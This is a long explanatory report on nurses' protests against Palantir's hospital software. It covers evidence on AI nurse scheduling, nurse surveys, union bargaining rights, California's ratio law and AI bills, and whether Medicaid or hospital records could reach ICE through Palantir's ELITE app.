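Another problem is that the Zürich model learned from the care that nurses recorded, which McMahon and colleagues acknowledge may differ from the real workload. On a ward that is always short of staff, nurses may skip some tasks and not have time to record others. A model trained on those records would underestimate how much nursing the ward needs, and could then recommend the same shortage again. Any tool that learns from past workloads carries this risk, but whether it affects Timpani depends on data that HCA hasn't described.

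### Does scheduling software treat nurses better or worse?

Few researchers have tested such software in a working hospital. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad (2026), in *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, reviewed the research on AI for managing nurses and found only 14 primary studies. They judged that just two had rigorously evaluated an AI system, and both concerned measuring workload, not scheduling. They also found little evidence about patient safety.

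One fairly detailed test, which their review doesn't include, took place in 2023 at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of handmade schedules with six months of schedules from the researchers' own software, for 156 nurses. The software showed nurses the reasons for their assignments. Time spent on scheduling fell from 32 hours a month to six, and the share of nurses' preferences that the schedules met rose from 72% to 88%. Nurses' average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

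The researchers then changed the software's priorities. With fairness first, it met 85% of preferences in this test. With efficiency first, it met 75% and shared the work less evenly, though it still did slightly better than the handmade schedules on both measures. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same program and give their nurses quite different schedules. This makes it more plausible that HCA's nurses have good reason to complain about preferences, but it also shows that software needn't be worse than a manager.

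The Taiwanese results call for caution because the researchers tested their own system at one hospital, without a comparison group. Their fairness figures also look odd. The researchers report that new nurses worked 69 night, 69 weekend and 69 overtime shifts, and 69 runs of consecutive nights, before the change, and 49 of each after it. Four different counts are very unlikely to match twice, so the claim that the software ended unfairness toward new nurses needs checking against the original rosters.

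The study can't show whether software leads to fewer nurses, because the researchers required the program to schedule a minimum number of nurses for each shift. They also didn't measure what happened to patients.

### What nurses say about AI in surveys

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024, nearly two years before its campaign against Palantir. Sixty percent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employer used software to determine patients' acuity from their records and predict how many hours of nursing they needed. Of those nurses, 69% said the software's result didn't match their own assessment.

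The 69% amounts to about 800 people, because it is a share of half the respondents rather than all of them. A mismatch could also mean that the computer rated patients as sicker than the nurse did, although Cathy Kennedy, then a vice president of the union, said in the press release that it underrates how sick they are. In hospitals with software that scores a patient's risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change the score. This may be the most worrying result, because a wrong score does much less damage if a nurse can correct it.

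Recruiting through the union could easily have made the answers more negative. The respondents amount to about 1% of NNU's current membership, and nurses with a complaint have more reason to fill in a survey from a union campaigning on the subject. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of members have had trouble with AI and they are four times as likely to reply as everyone else, half of the replies would come from them. The union's members may also differ from other nurses, since some joined or became active because of disputes with their employers. On the other hand, nurses might be more honest in a survey from their union than in one from their employer.

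Nurses responded much more positively in a March 2024 survey by the American Nurses Foundation, a charity linked to a professional association. According to McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, between 63% and 70% rated each of eight uses of AI "very helpful." The share who called a use "very risky" ranged from 18% for improving productivity to 38% for helping with diagnosis and clinical decisions. In McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses’ perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, 64% of nurses wanted more AI tools in their work.

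The surveys conflict less than they seem to. NNU asked whether nurses trusted their employers, while the others asked whether AI could be useful. A nurse could want a tool that writes up her notes and still expect her hospital to use another one to cut staff. McKinsey also has an interest in the subject, because it's a consulting firm that advises health companies. *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* (2026), which describes McKinsey's more recent survey, reports that nurses still weren't using AI widely. McKinsey concluded that wider use would probably require proof that the tools are safe and work in practice, along with data privacy and clear accountability, and NNU has asked for much the same.

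The studies by researchers with the least obvious stake in the answer are small. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025), from Bern University of Applied Sciences, reports on focus groups with Swiss nurses and nurse leaders about scheduling software they hadn't used yet. In a related study by the same team, *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025), nurses and managers thought AI could make schedules fairer and save time, but they worried about unreliable data, system failures and the loss of human oversight. Focus groups can show what worries nurses but not how many share those worries, and Swiss nurses' expectations may not match the experience of HCA's nurses in Florida or Texas.

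### An independent test of Timpani

No independent study of Timpani, or of any other Palantir staffing tool, seems to have been published. None of the 28 publications in Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad's review is about such a tool. The review isn't conclusive, because it left out tools that only follow fixed rules, and Timpani's schedule generator might be one of them. An updated search for the review in August 2026 also found nothing new, although the Zürich study had been out for almost a year. But HCA has good reason to publicize a favorable independent study, and its own accounts of Timpani rely on internal figures. The same is true of Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General.

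HCA could have run a very good test, because it installed Timpani in stages, from nine hospitals to as many as 130. Had it chosen the order by lottery, researchers could have compared hospitals that already had the tool with similar ones still waiting. It could still do this with any hospitals that remain. An adequate study would need outside researchers with access to the raw data, and it would measure at least:

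- the hours of nursing per patient on each shift, adjusted for acuity, before and after Timpani
- the patients-per-nurse target in the software, and who sets it
- how far the forecasts were from the number and needs of the patients who came
- how often managers changed a schedule, and whether the changes helped
- nurses' own ratings of their workload after each shift, which hospitals rarely use to guide staffing, according to Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*
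- how many nurses quit, and how many patients died or had to return to the hospital.

The software's effect on deaths would take the longest to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% rise in the odds of death from a starting rate of 1.3%, researchers would need roughly 270,000 patients in each group, and more if the software changed staffing by less than one patient per nurse. HCA is one of the few hospital companies large enough to provide that many. Researchers could get useful results much sooner, probably within months, by measuring nursing hours per patient, which HCA should be able to calculate from its payroll and bed records.

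## What say do nurses have over staffing software under contracts and law?

Federal law lets a nurses' union bargain over how scheduling software changes its members' hours, including weekend shifts, but usually not over which company the hospital buys it from. The union also can't make a hospital negotiate about Palantir's work for ICE. These limits largely explain why nurses protested in the street as well as raising the dispute in bargaining.

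### What a hospital has to bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that covers most private employers, requires a hospital to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other working conditions. If a new program gave nurses more night shifts, their union could demand talks about the change. But neither side has to agree, and if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the hospital can usually impose its last offer.

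Management keeps control of basic business decisions. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a company closing part of its business had to bargain over the effects on workers but not over the decision itself. Similarly, a hospital probably doesn't have to bargain over which supplier it buys software from. Letting a program assign shifts affects working conditions more directly, so a union has a better argument that the hospital must bargain over that decision.

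Bargaining over effects can give workers very little. A memorandum on AI from Harvard University (2026), which is about university staff, not nurses, leaves the use of AI to the university's "sole discretion." The union can raise concerns in a committee, and the university will bargain over the effects on working conditions as far as federal law requires. In return, the union withdraws its own proposal on AI.

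Timing also limits what nurses can do in bargaining. Most union contracts ban strikes while they are in force, and many give management broad rights that may cover new technology. A union must give ten days' written notice before it strikes or pickets at a hospital. These rules do not stop nurses from marching to a pension fund or a venture capital firm on a day off.

The federal law doesn't cover public employers, so nurses at Cook County's hospital bargain under Illinois law, and the University of California's 25,000 nurses bargain under California law. The California nurses ratified a four-year contract in November 2025, according to *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract* (Morris, 2025).

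### What a union can ask to see

A private hospital must give a union the information the union needs to bargain or to enforce its contract. The union's right is strongest for information about its own members' work. At an HCA hospital, this would probably include the patients-per-nurse target in Timpani, the rules for assigning shifts and the talent profiles of the nurses the union represents. This information would help to establish whether the software or the target causes a shift to be understaffed.

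The union would have to show why it needed information less directly related to its members' work, such as the price in a supplier's contract. A hospital can also object that information is confidential, but it must then discuss a compromise, such as blacking out parts of a document. MaineHealth can therefore defend its refusal to disclose its Palantir contract more easily than it could defend refusing to disclose a staffing target. A union that thinks a hospital is unlawfully withholding information can complain to the National Labor Relations Board, though a contested case can take years.

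### What nurses have won in contracts

NNU's affiliates had already won contract language on AI at HCA. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals in six states ratified three-year contracts that, in the union's words, give them "a say in the implementation of new technology," according to *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* in Becker's Hospital Review. The union announced the ratification on October 22, apparently in 2024. If that year is right, HCA expanded Timpani to many more hospitals while the contracts were in force.

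"A say" presumably means that HCA must consult nurses about new tools, which is much weaker than a right to reject them. The clause may also give nurses little influence over tools that a hospital installed before the contract began. The protests suggest that the union found the clause inadequate. If the contracts run out in 2027, a public campaign in 2026 would also help the union prepare for the next negotiations, although it hasn't given this as a reason.

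The New York State Nurses Association, another NNU affiliate, won its first AI safeguards at NewYork-Presbyterian in February 2026 after a 41-day strike. World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, quotes the clause. If AI "directly causes" a reduction in the number of employees, the hospital must "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid it. The hospital can still cut the jobs after the meeting. It can also easily avoid the requirement by not replacing nurses who leave and blaming its budget, because the clause covers only reductions that AI "directly" causes.

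The same round of contracts also included enforceable staffing standards, which could restrict staffing software more. According to National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2026* (2026), every hospital in the dispute agreed to these standards with "make-whole remedies," which generally means compensation for a breach. A hospital that follows a program's advice to run a shift below the standard could have to pay compensation. The nurses don't need to prove that AI caused the shortage, or even know which program the hospital used.

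Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a group of unions outside NNU, tried a more cooperative approach in 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), a report published by MIT's business school, calls their agreement the first comprehensive attempt by a major health care employer and its unions to build workers' views into the adoption of AI. It also describes "differing understandings" of the word "inception." The difference matters because a hospital that consults nurses only after signing with a supplier has already made the decision NNU is campaigning about.

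### California's ratios

A legal limit on patients per nurse applies whatever the software recommends and whoever made it. California passed the first such law for all its general hospitals in 1999, and the ratios took effect in 2004. State regulations now set these limits:

| Unit | Most patients per nurse |
|---|---|
| Operating room; trauma patients in the emergency department | 1 |
| Intensive care, labor and delivery, recovery after surgery | 2 |
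| Step-down (between intensive care and an ordinary ward) | 3 |
| Emergency department, children's ward, heart monitoring | 4 |
| Medical and surgical wards | 5 |
| Psychiatric ward | 6 |

The limits apply at all times, so a hospital has to cover for nurses on their breaks. They set only minimum staffing, and a hospital must add staff when its patients are sick enough to need more care, which it determines with a system based on nurses' assessments.

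On the invented ward with 24 patients, management could cut a shift from six nurses to four by raising its target from four patients per nurse to six. This would be illegal on a medical ward in California, where each nurse can have at most five patients, so the ward would need five nurses (24 ÷ 5 = 4.8). If 28 patients turned up, it would need six (28 ÷ 5 = 5.6), even if the software had forecast 24. The hospital would have to find another nurse or move patients elsewhere.

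Software could still recommend five nurses instead of six without breaking the ratio, and only the rule about sicker patients would prevent that cut. That rule is much harder to enforce, because an inspector can count nurses and patients in a few minutes but has to judge whether the hospital measured acuity properly.

### The other states where nurses protested

Most of the August protests took place where no such limit exists. As of 2025, Illinois and Texas relied on staffing committees, with bedside nurses holding at least 55% of the seats in Illinois and 60% in Texas. The committee recommends a staffing plan, which the hospital must consider, but the hospital makes the final decision. A committee at one of HCA's Texas hospitals could reasonably ask which target the hospital enters into Timpani and recommend a different one.

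In 2025, Maine, North Carolina, Louisiana and Washington, DC, had no required nurse-to-patient ratios for ordinary hospital wards and no comparable committee law. Hospitals there mainly had to meet Medicare's general requirement to have "adequate" numbers of nurses. California would limit Rebecca Speas's cardiac unit in Asheville to four patients per nurse or fewer, but a "skeleton crew" at Mission would break no numerical rule in North Carolina. Nurses there have to win a limit in their contract instead. In Washington, more than 2,200 nurses at MedStar Washington Hospital Center won a contract that requires staffing to keep nurses immediately available for patients, according to National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine January-February-March 2026* (2026).

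NNU has long wanted Congress to set national nurse-to-patient ratios. Lawmakers have repeatedly introduced bills to do this, but Congress has never passed one.

Hospital groups object that ratios are rigid and expensive. They argue that five fairly healthy patients may need less care than three very sick ones, that managers should be free to use other staff, and that a hospital that can't find enough nurses will have to close beds. Closing beds is a real problem, especially in rural areas, because the patients still need care somewhere. Nurses reply that hospitals already have the freedom to staff for sicker patients and often use it to save money, and that better conditions would bring back nurses who have left. The Queensland study supports them on patient safety, though it can't show that every rural American hospital could hire enough nurses.

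The argument that patients' needs differ also supports using software that measures acuity well, but Timpani can't do that if it really uses no patient data.

### The nurses' bills in Sacramento

National Nurses United (NNU) named no bill in its August demands, but its California affiliate was sponsoring two AI bills at the time. NNU had announced that hundreds of nurses would lobby for its bills in the state capital on May 19, 2026. That same day, the hospitals' lobbyist urged the Assembly to vote against one of them (Farouk, 2026, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). Neither AI bill mentioned nurse scheduling or staffing in its final text.

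AB 1979 became law on September 30, in a much weaker form than the nurses first wanted. The March version would have banned AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Farouk objected that the ban could affect tools hospitals had used for years, such as alerts that a patient is getting worse. He also thought it unfair to make hospitals "ensure" independent judgment when only the individual clinician can exercise it.

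The legislature met much of this objection. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians can use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars hospitals from letting AI independently perform work that legally requires a license. In August, Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) still listed Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which makes a widely used patient record system, among the opponents. But the hospital association eventually moved from opposition to neutrality, according to California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026).

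The law probably doesn't cover Timpani's schedules. It defines clinical decision support as AI that helps with decisions about the "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment," and assigning shifts is none of these. Bed management is more likely to be covered, since a recommended transfer or discharge can change when a patient gets care. A program that scores how sick patients are could also be covered, even if the hospital then uses the score for staffing.

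### The bill Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 would have protected nurses who disagree with AI. If a program rated a patient as low risk, but a nurse thought he looked worse and called for help, her employer couldn't have punished her solely for overriding the program, under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). If she had trusted a wrong score and the patient had died, the hospital couldn't have argued that her failure to override it cleared the hospital of liability, but it could still have argued that she shared the blame.

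Hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers opposed the bill. In August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned that workers could ignore potentially life-saving advice and that employers would risk being sued for correcting a nurse's mistake. The concern is serious because nurses can be wrong, but the final text kept their duty to meet professional standards and barred only punishment based solely on the override. A hospital could therefore still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment.

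The coalition also complained that a requirement to disclose details of AI tools would create paperwork. The legislature removed the requirement before the final vote on August 31, four days after the Palantir protests. The removal was a loss for the nurses. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, had said in a National Nurses United press release that employers introduce AI "most of the time without our knowledge."

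Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill said the commissioner didn't have to make final decisions on such questions. Still, to decide whether a hospital fired a nurse for overriding AI or for bad care, the commissioner would often have needed to understand the care, so the objection had some merit.

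### Firing by software

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list that day. The two he vetoed would both have protected health care workers.

One of the new laws, which Newsom signed in 2026, bans employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). He had vetoed an earlier "No Robo Bosses Act" in October 2025, partly because he thought its restrictions too broad, according to HR Dive. Under the 2026 law, a California hospital couldn't fire a nurse just because its scheduling software gave her a low rating for rarely picking up extra shifts. A manager could still look at the rating, agree with it and fire her, and the ban doesn't cover software that gives her worse shifts.

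## Can hospital data reach immigration agents through Palantir?

ICE has obtained Medicaid data on millions of patients and passed some of it to Palantir. But there seems to be no publicly known case of a hospital's own records reaching ICE through Palantir's hospital software. Protest material often leaves this difference unclear. In its announcement of the February vigil, National Nurses United said that ICE was arresting people "using Medicaid data" and that hospital executives were "clamoring to hand over patient data to Palantir." A reader could easily conclude that the hospitals' data were going to ICE. The Medicaid data came from the federal government, which could have given it to ICE even if no hospital had bought Palantir's software.

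### How ICE got Medicaid data

States run Medicaid and report on their enrollees to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Immigrants without legal status can't enroll, but Medicaid can pay a hospital for treating them in an emergency. Suppose a woman without legal status gives birth at a hospital in Chicago. The hospital bills Medicaid, the state reports the payment to CMS, and a federal database then has a record of her, possibly with her home address. This happens whatever software the hospital uses.

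For years, the government promised not to use such records against immigrants. ICE had a policy against it from at least 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). That changed in June 2025. Kindy and Seitz reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration gives personal data of immigrant Medicaid enrollees to deportation officials* (2025) that Medicaid officials had tried to block the first transfer on legal and ethical grounds, but two top advisers to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to comply. (Harrison dates the transfer to July, but the court also puts it in June.) The data covered millions of noncitizens in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, DC, according to KFF's *Potential Implications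 of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026).

GBH (2025) reported that twenty states, led by California, sued on July 1. The same month, CMS and ICE signed an agreement that gave selected ICE employees direct access to the Medicaid database for renewable two-month periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the database included nearly 80 million patients.

### What the court allowed

In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred ICE from using the 20 states' data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had dropped a long-standing promise without considering how much patients, states and hospitals relied on it, or whether ICE needed anything beyond addresses. He didn't think sharing the data was illegal in itself.

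The agencies then published their reasons, and on December 29 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let ICE have part of what it wanted. The table compares the agreement with the December order.

| | July 2025 agreement | December 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | The 22 states that were suing by then |
| Whose data | Apparently anyone on Medicaid, including citizens | Only immigrants living in the country unlawfully |
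| What ICE can get | Name, address, locality, phone number, date of birth, sex, race, ethnicity, Medicaid number and Social Security number | Address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid number, and citizenship and immigration status |

The states had argued that the agencies ignored HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. Chhabria replied that HIPAA's regulations permit disclosures for law enforcement, including immigration enforcement. But he kept medical records off limits, writing that it was difficult to imagine ICE needing them for any legitimate purpose.

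The order doesn't protect people in the other 28 states or in Washington, DC. That leaves out four of the eight cities where nurses protested in August: Asheville, Austin, New Orleans and Washington.

Even in the 22 states, CMS may struggle to follow the order. KFF examined the version of the Medicaid database that researchers use and found no marker for people without legal status. The closest category, people who qualify only for emergency payments, also includes some lawful immigrants, such as green card holders still in the five-year wait for full coverage. Sending ICE everyone in that category would break the order. The researchers' version is also almost two years old, so many of its addresses could be out of date, although CMS probably has newer ones.

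### What an ICE officer sees in ELITE

In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE uses a Palantir app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) to choose where to look for people. The app combines addresses from HHS and other sources and puts a pin on a map for each person ICE might deport.

An officer who selects a pin gets a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth and the registration number the government assigns to immigrants, according to QOSHE's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* (2026). The dossier also includes a score out of 100 for how likely the address is to be current. Nothing reported about the dossier suggests that it includes diagnoses or treatment.

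The officer can filter the map by categories such as "Criminality" and "Location" and select many people at once by drawing a shape around them. A Particle News summary lists two data sources besides HHS: the federal agency that handles immigration applications, and a system called CLEAR, which may be a commercial database from Thomson Reuters.

An ICE officer identified as JB described the app as "kind of like Google Maps" in a court case about a raid in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*. JB said that officers go to places with many pins and avoid a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lives there. If the score works like a probability, a hypothetical block with ten pins, each scored 70, would be expected to have about seven of those ten people living there (10 × 0.7 = 7).

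A recent address is therefore valuable to ICE. Someone who moved last year may have given the new address to a Medicaid office but not to immigration authorities. Adding it could raise the person's score enough for officers to go there. If the address is wrong, officers could go to the home of someone they weren't looking for.

Palantir told the digital rights group EFF that its role in ELITE is "data integration," which lets ICE use sources "to which it has access." That description is fair but understates the software's importance, because ICE would find a list of millions of addresses much harder to use without a map, a score and a way to connect each address to a deportation case.

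### Did ELITE's addresses come from Medicaid?

The January report names HHS as a source of ELITE's addresses. Fortune's summary more specifically says the app works "by tapping Medicaid data." Medicaid is the most likely source, because ICE had been receiving its data since June 2025 and mainly wanted current addresses from it. But HHS also has the addresses of adults who take in unaccompanied migrant children, so some or all of ELITE's HHS data could have come from those records.

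Government lawyers have denied that ICE was using the disputed Medicaid data in early 2026. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes their February 20 message, in which they said ICE had neither put the data into any system its officers use nor used it in any operation. On March 13, they said the states' Medicaid data was still outside ICE's enforcement databases.

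These statements conflict with the union's claim in February that reporting "confirms" ICE was using Medicaid data to arrest people, but they don't settle the question. The lawyers were discussing data that ICE had requested while the court's limits were in force, so they may not have meant the June 2025 transfer or data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE also turned out to be wrong about where its files were.

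ELITE was therefore probably built to use Medicaid addresses and may well have used them, but no published record seems to trace an arrest to such an address. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE to obtain its Palantir contracts, training material and messages with the company. Those records could show which data ELITE received and when.

### The file that ICE sent to Palantir

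In January 2026, CMS gave ICE much more data than the December order allowed. One data set, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Another, sent on January 7, covered millions of people, including some in the country legally.

In March, the states asked the court to enforce its order. At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). Chhabria warned that if the government couldn't be careful enough, "then it can't use the information." In late May, after the government admitted the improper transfers, he paused the sharing of the states' data for immigration enforcement.

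ICE was supposed to delete the data it shouldn't have received. But in July, the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January 7 file again. ICE deleted that copy, then searched more widely a day later and found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every version.

In a July 16 motion, the states then disclosed that ICE had also shared the improperly obtained data with Palantir. NPR's story *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026) reports that ICE sent the data in a Microsoft Teams chat. When the states asked how the government knew that Palantir had purged the data, the government answered that someone had deleted it from the chat. It also handed over a redacted transcript in which ICE staff seem to ask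 Palantir to delete the file.

Deleting a file from a chat doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data on the government's instructions. That is a stronger assurance, but the states would need the company's own records to check it.

The episode is the best evidence for the nurses' concern about Palantir and health data, because it shows that millions of patients' data reached the company improperly. However, the data came from ICE rather than from a hospital, and the episode doesn't show that it entered ELITE. The file's presence in a chat is also consistent with the lawyers' statement in March that the data was outside ICE's enforcement databases. ICE may have sent the file to Palantir to have the data prepared for use, but this is a guess.

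On September 3, a week after the protests, Chhabria ruled that ICE can't have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also skeptical about giving ICE data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including people in the DACA program, who came as children. He told the two sides to negotiate the details. There seems to have been no later ruling by early December, and it is unclear whether the pause from May was still in force.

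### Hospitals' own records

Hospitals also have patients' addresses, along with much more sensitive information. The nurses fear that Palantir, which serves both hospitals and ICE, could pass these records from the hospitals to ICE.

The factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee doesn't report any case of hospital data reaching immigration agents through Palantir, although the company's opponents have strong reasons to publicize one. It says "there is a concern" that medical information could be used for deportations. Under the heading "Healthcare data is being used for immigration enforcement," it lists Medicaid's transfers to ICE beside a clause from a New York hospital contract. The heading is accurate for Medicaid, but the clause isn't evidence that ICE received anything from New York's hospitals.

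The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a secret transfer from a hospital's system could go undiscovered for a long time. Patients rarely learn how immigration agents found them, and the public learned about the Medicaid file only because 22 states were already in court and could demand documents.

The danger also varies a lot between hospital tools. HCA says that the scheduling tool Timpani uses no patient data. Even if its forecasts use daily patient totals, a total of 24 patients on a ward would be useless for finding anyone. Software for appealing insurers' claim denials, however, may need a patient's name, diagnosis and clinical notes. MaineHealth, which has given assurances about its patients' data, uses Palantir for such appeals. A nurse worried about privacy therefore has more reason to ask about billing software than about Timpani, the tool that most of the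 protesters discussed.

### What HIPAA lets a contractor do

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) lets a hospital share records, without the patients' consent, with a contractor that needs them for its work for the hospital. The hospital and the contractor, which HIPAA calls a "business associate," must sign an agreement that limits how the contractor uses the records.

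If a hospital hires Palantir to help with denied claims, for example, the software can read the notes that show why a patient needed an operation. Palantir's staff can also see records if their work requires it, even if the hospital controls the data. But Palantir may not copy patients' addresses into ELITE on its own initiative. That would break the law and its agreement with the hospital, and the government could fine Palantir directly.

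These legal limits are serious, but they can be enforced only if someone notices a violation. A hospital can check logs of who opened its records and whether anyone exported them, if its contract gives it access to those logs. HHS enforces HIPAA, and patients can't sue under it. HHS also gave ICE the Medicaid data, so immigrant patients might reasonably doubt that it would protect them vigorously.

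### Palantir's statements about keeping data apart

After the disclosure in July, Palantir told NPR that "our customers control their own data and manage access to that data." It said its employees use a customer's data only to help integrate and analyze it, and don't store it or use it for the company's own purposes. In a March 6 letter, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had built privacy controls to meet the principles of the European Union's data protection law well before that law was final.

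Palantir could plausibly keep its customers' data separate. Hospitals and ICE can use the same product without sharing a database, much as two companies can use the same email provider without reading each other's messages. According to the factsheet, at least four federal agencies use Foundry, including HHS and ICE's parent department, but this doesn't show that hospitals' records are in the same system as the agencies' data. Palantir also has a commercial reason to keep the data separate, because hospitals and companies would be much less likely to buy its software if it passed their data to the government.

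Still, these are the company's own assurances, and customer control protects patients only if the customer behaves well. ICE, the customer in the Medicaid case, had data it wasn't entitled to and sent it to Palantir over a chat program. Good access controls inside Foundry would not have prevented that.

Hospital staff could make a similar mistake by sending Palantir more records than it needs. That would be a privacy breach, but the records would reach ICE only if someone passed them on. An independent audit of a hospital's system would be better evidence than Palantir's general promises, especially if the auditors could see both Palantir's and the hospital's access logs.

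### What a subpoena could reach

ICE can demand a hospital's records without any connection to its databases by issuing an administrative subpoena, a written demand that no judge has to approve. If the hospital refuses, ICE has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. HIPAA permits a hospital to comply if the information is relevant, the request is specific and limited, and data that doesn't identify patients wouldn't be enough. A judge's order or warrant is much harder to refuse.

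The request could cover anything the hospital holds, including names, addresses and dates of treatment. ICE could also try to subpoena Palantir for any hospital data the company holds. Palantir might object that the data belongs to the hospital, and the result would depend on the contract, where the data is stored and how the court views the request. HIPAA doesn't completely prevent this, since it lets contractors disclose records when the law requires it.

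In November 2026, a judge ordered New York's city government to hand over information that federal authorities had subpoenaed about people living in a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026). Hospital records have extra protection under HIPAA, but the case shows that resistance can fail and that the federal government is willing to go to court for the records of institutions that serve immigrants.

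Palantir's software could make a broad request easier to fulfill. Suppose ICE asks for the address of every patient who was born abroad and visited an emergency department in the past year. A hospital that keeps its records in several programs might convince a judge that compiling the list would take too much work. If software had joined those records, an employee might produce the list in an afternoon. The difference may be small, because modern patient record systems can also produce long lists quickly. Any other supplier's software that joins the data would have the same effect as Palantir's.

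### The clause in New York's contract

Palantir's contract with New York City's public hospitals, which ended in 2026, let the company "de-identify" patients' health information and use the result "for purposes other than research." De-identifying data means removing names and other details that point to a person. The permitted purposes could include testing software, improving a product or developing one for another customer. The quoted words don't limit them to work that would help New York's patients.

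A contractor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify records for its own use. Once the records are properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer restricts what happens to them. The contractor can meet HIPAA's de-identification standard by removing 18 types of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers and exact dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

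Re-identification usually works by matching the remaining details with another list that has names. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in data without names. She matched his date of birth, sex and ZIP code with a list of voters.

A few ordinary details can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a ZIP code has 20,000 residents, half of them female, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are 58,400 combinations of sex and exact date of birth (2 × 80 × 365), or about three for every resident. Most residents will be the only person with their combination, so anyone with a list of names and birthdays can find them.

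If the data instead gave only the year of birth and a larger area with 400,000 people, each combination of sex and birth year would match about 2,500 people (400,000 ÷ 160). Removing exact dates and small areas therefore protects patients well. But a rare disease, or an unusual injury that was in the news, can narrow the group again. Doctors' notes are a particular problem because they may mention a patient's employer or village, which software can miss when it removes names. According to the factsheet, Palantir's work for the New York hospitals involved scanning patients' notes.

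Re-identification is possible, as the factsheet states, but it would be a slow and unreliable way for ICE to find people. ICE needs names and current addresses, which de-identification removes. To recover them, it would have to match the records to a second list that shares some of the same details, and immigration files are unlikely to contain diagnoses. A subpoena for the original records would be far more useful.

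The clause is better evidence for a different complaint, that a company could profit from patients' data without the patients' knowledge. The factsheet says that it "appears to be a standard clause" in Palantir's contracts, but the example it gives is New York's contract. Other hospitals could easily show whether their agreements include it by publishing the relevant part.

### Patients who stay away

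Fear of data sharing can harm patients even if no hospital record ever reaches ICE. For example, a man with chest pain may stay home because he thinks the hospital will report him.

KFF and *The New York Times* surveyed immigrant adults in 2025, before CMS gave public notice of its new policy in November. About half (51%) were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with ICE or CBP. Since January 2025, 14% said they or a family member had avoided medical care because of immigration-related concerns. The share was 20% among parents and 48% among people who were probably undocumented.

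Concern about data sharing was much more common than avoidance. Of the immigrants surveyed, 51% were concerned and 14% reported avoidance, so at least 37% were concerned but reported no avoidance. The 48% avoidance rate among people who were probably undocumented is still alarming, and it is the figure most likely to be too low, since people who fear the government may be reluctant to answer a survey.

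The survey can't show how much of the avoidance came from data sharing. "Immigration-related concerns" could also mean fear of meeting agents on the way to a clinic or inside it, especially after the administration opened hospitals to enforcement. The answers rely on memory, and one person's decision to stay home could be counted for several relatives. The survey came before the public learned about ELITE and the file in the Teams chat, so concern about data may have grown since.

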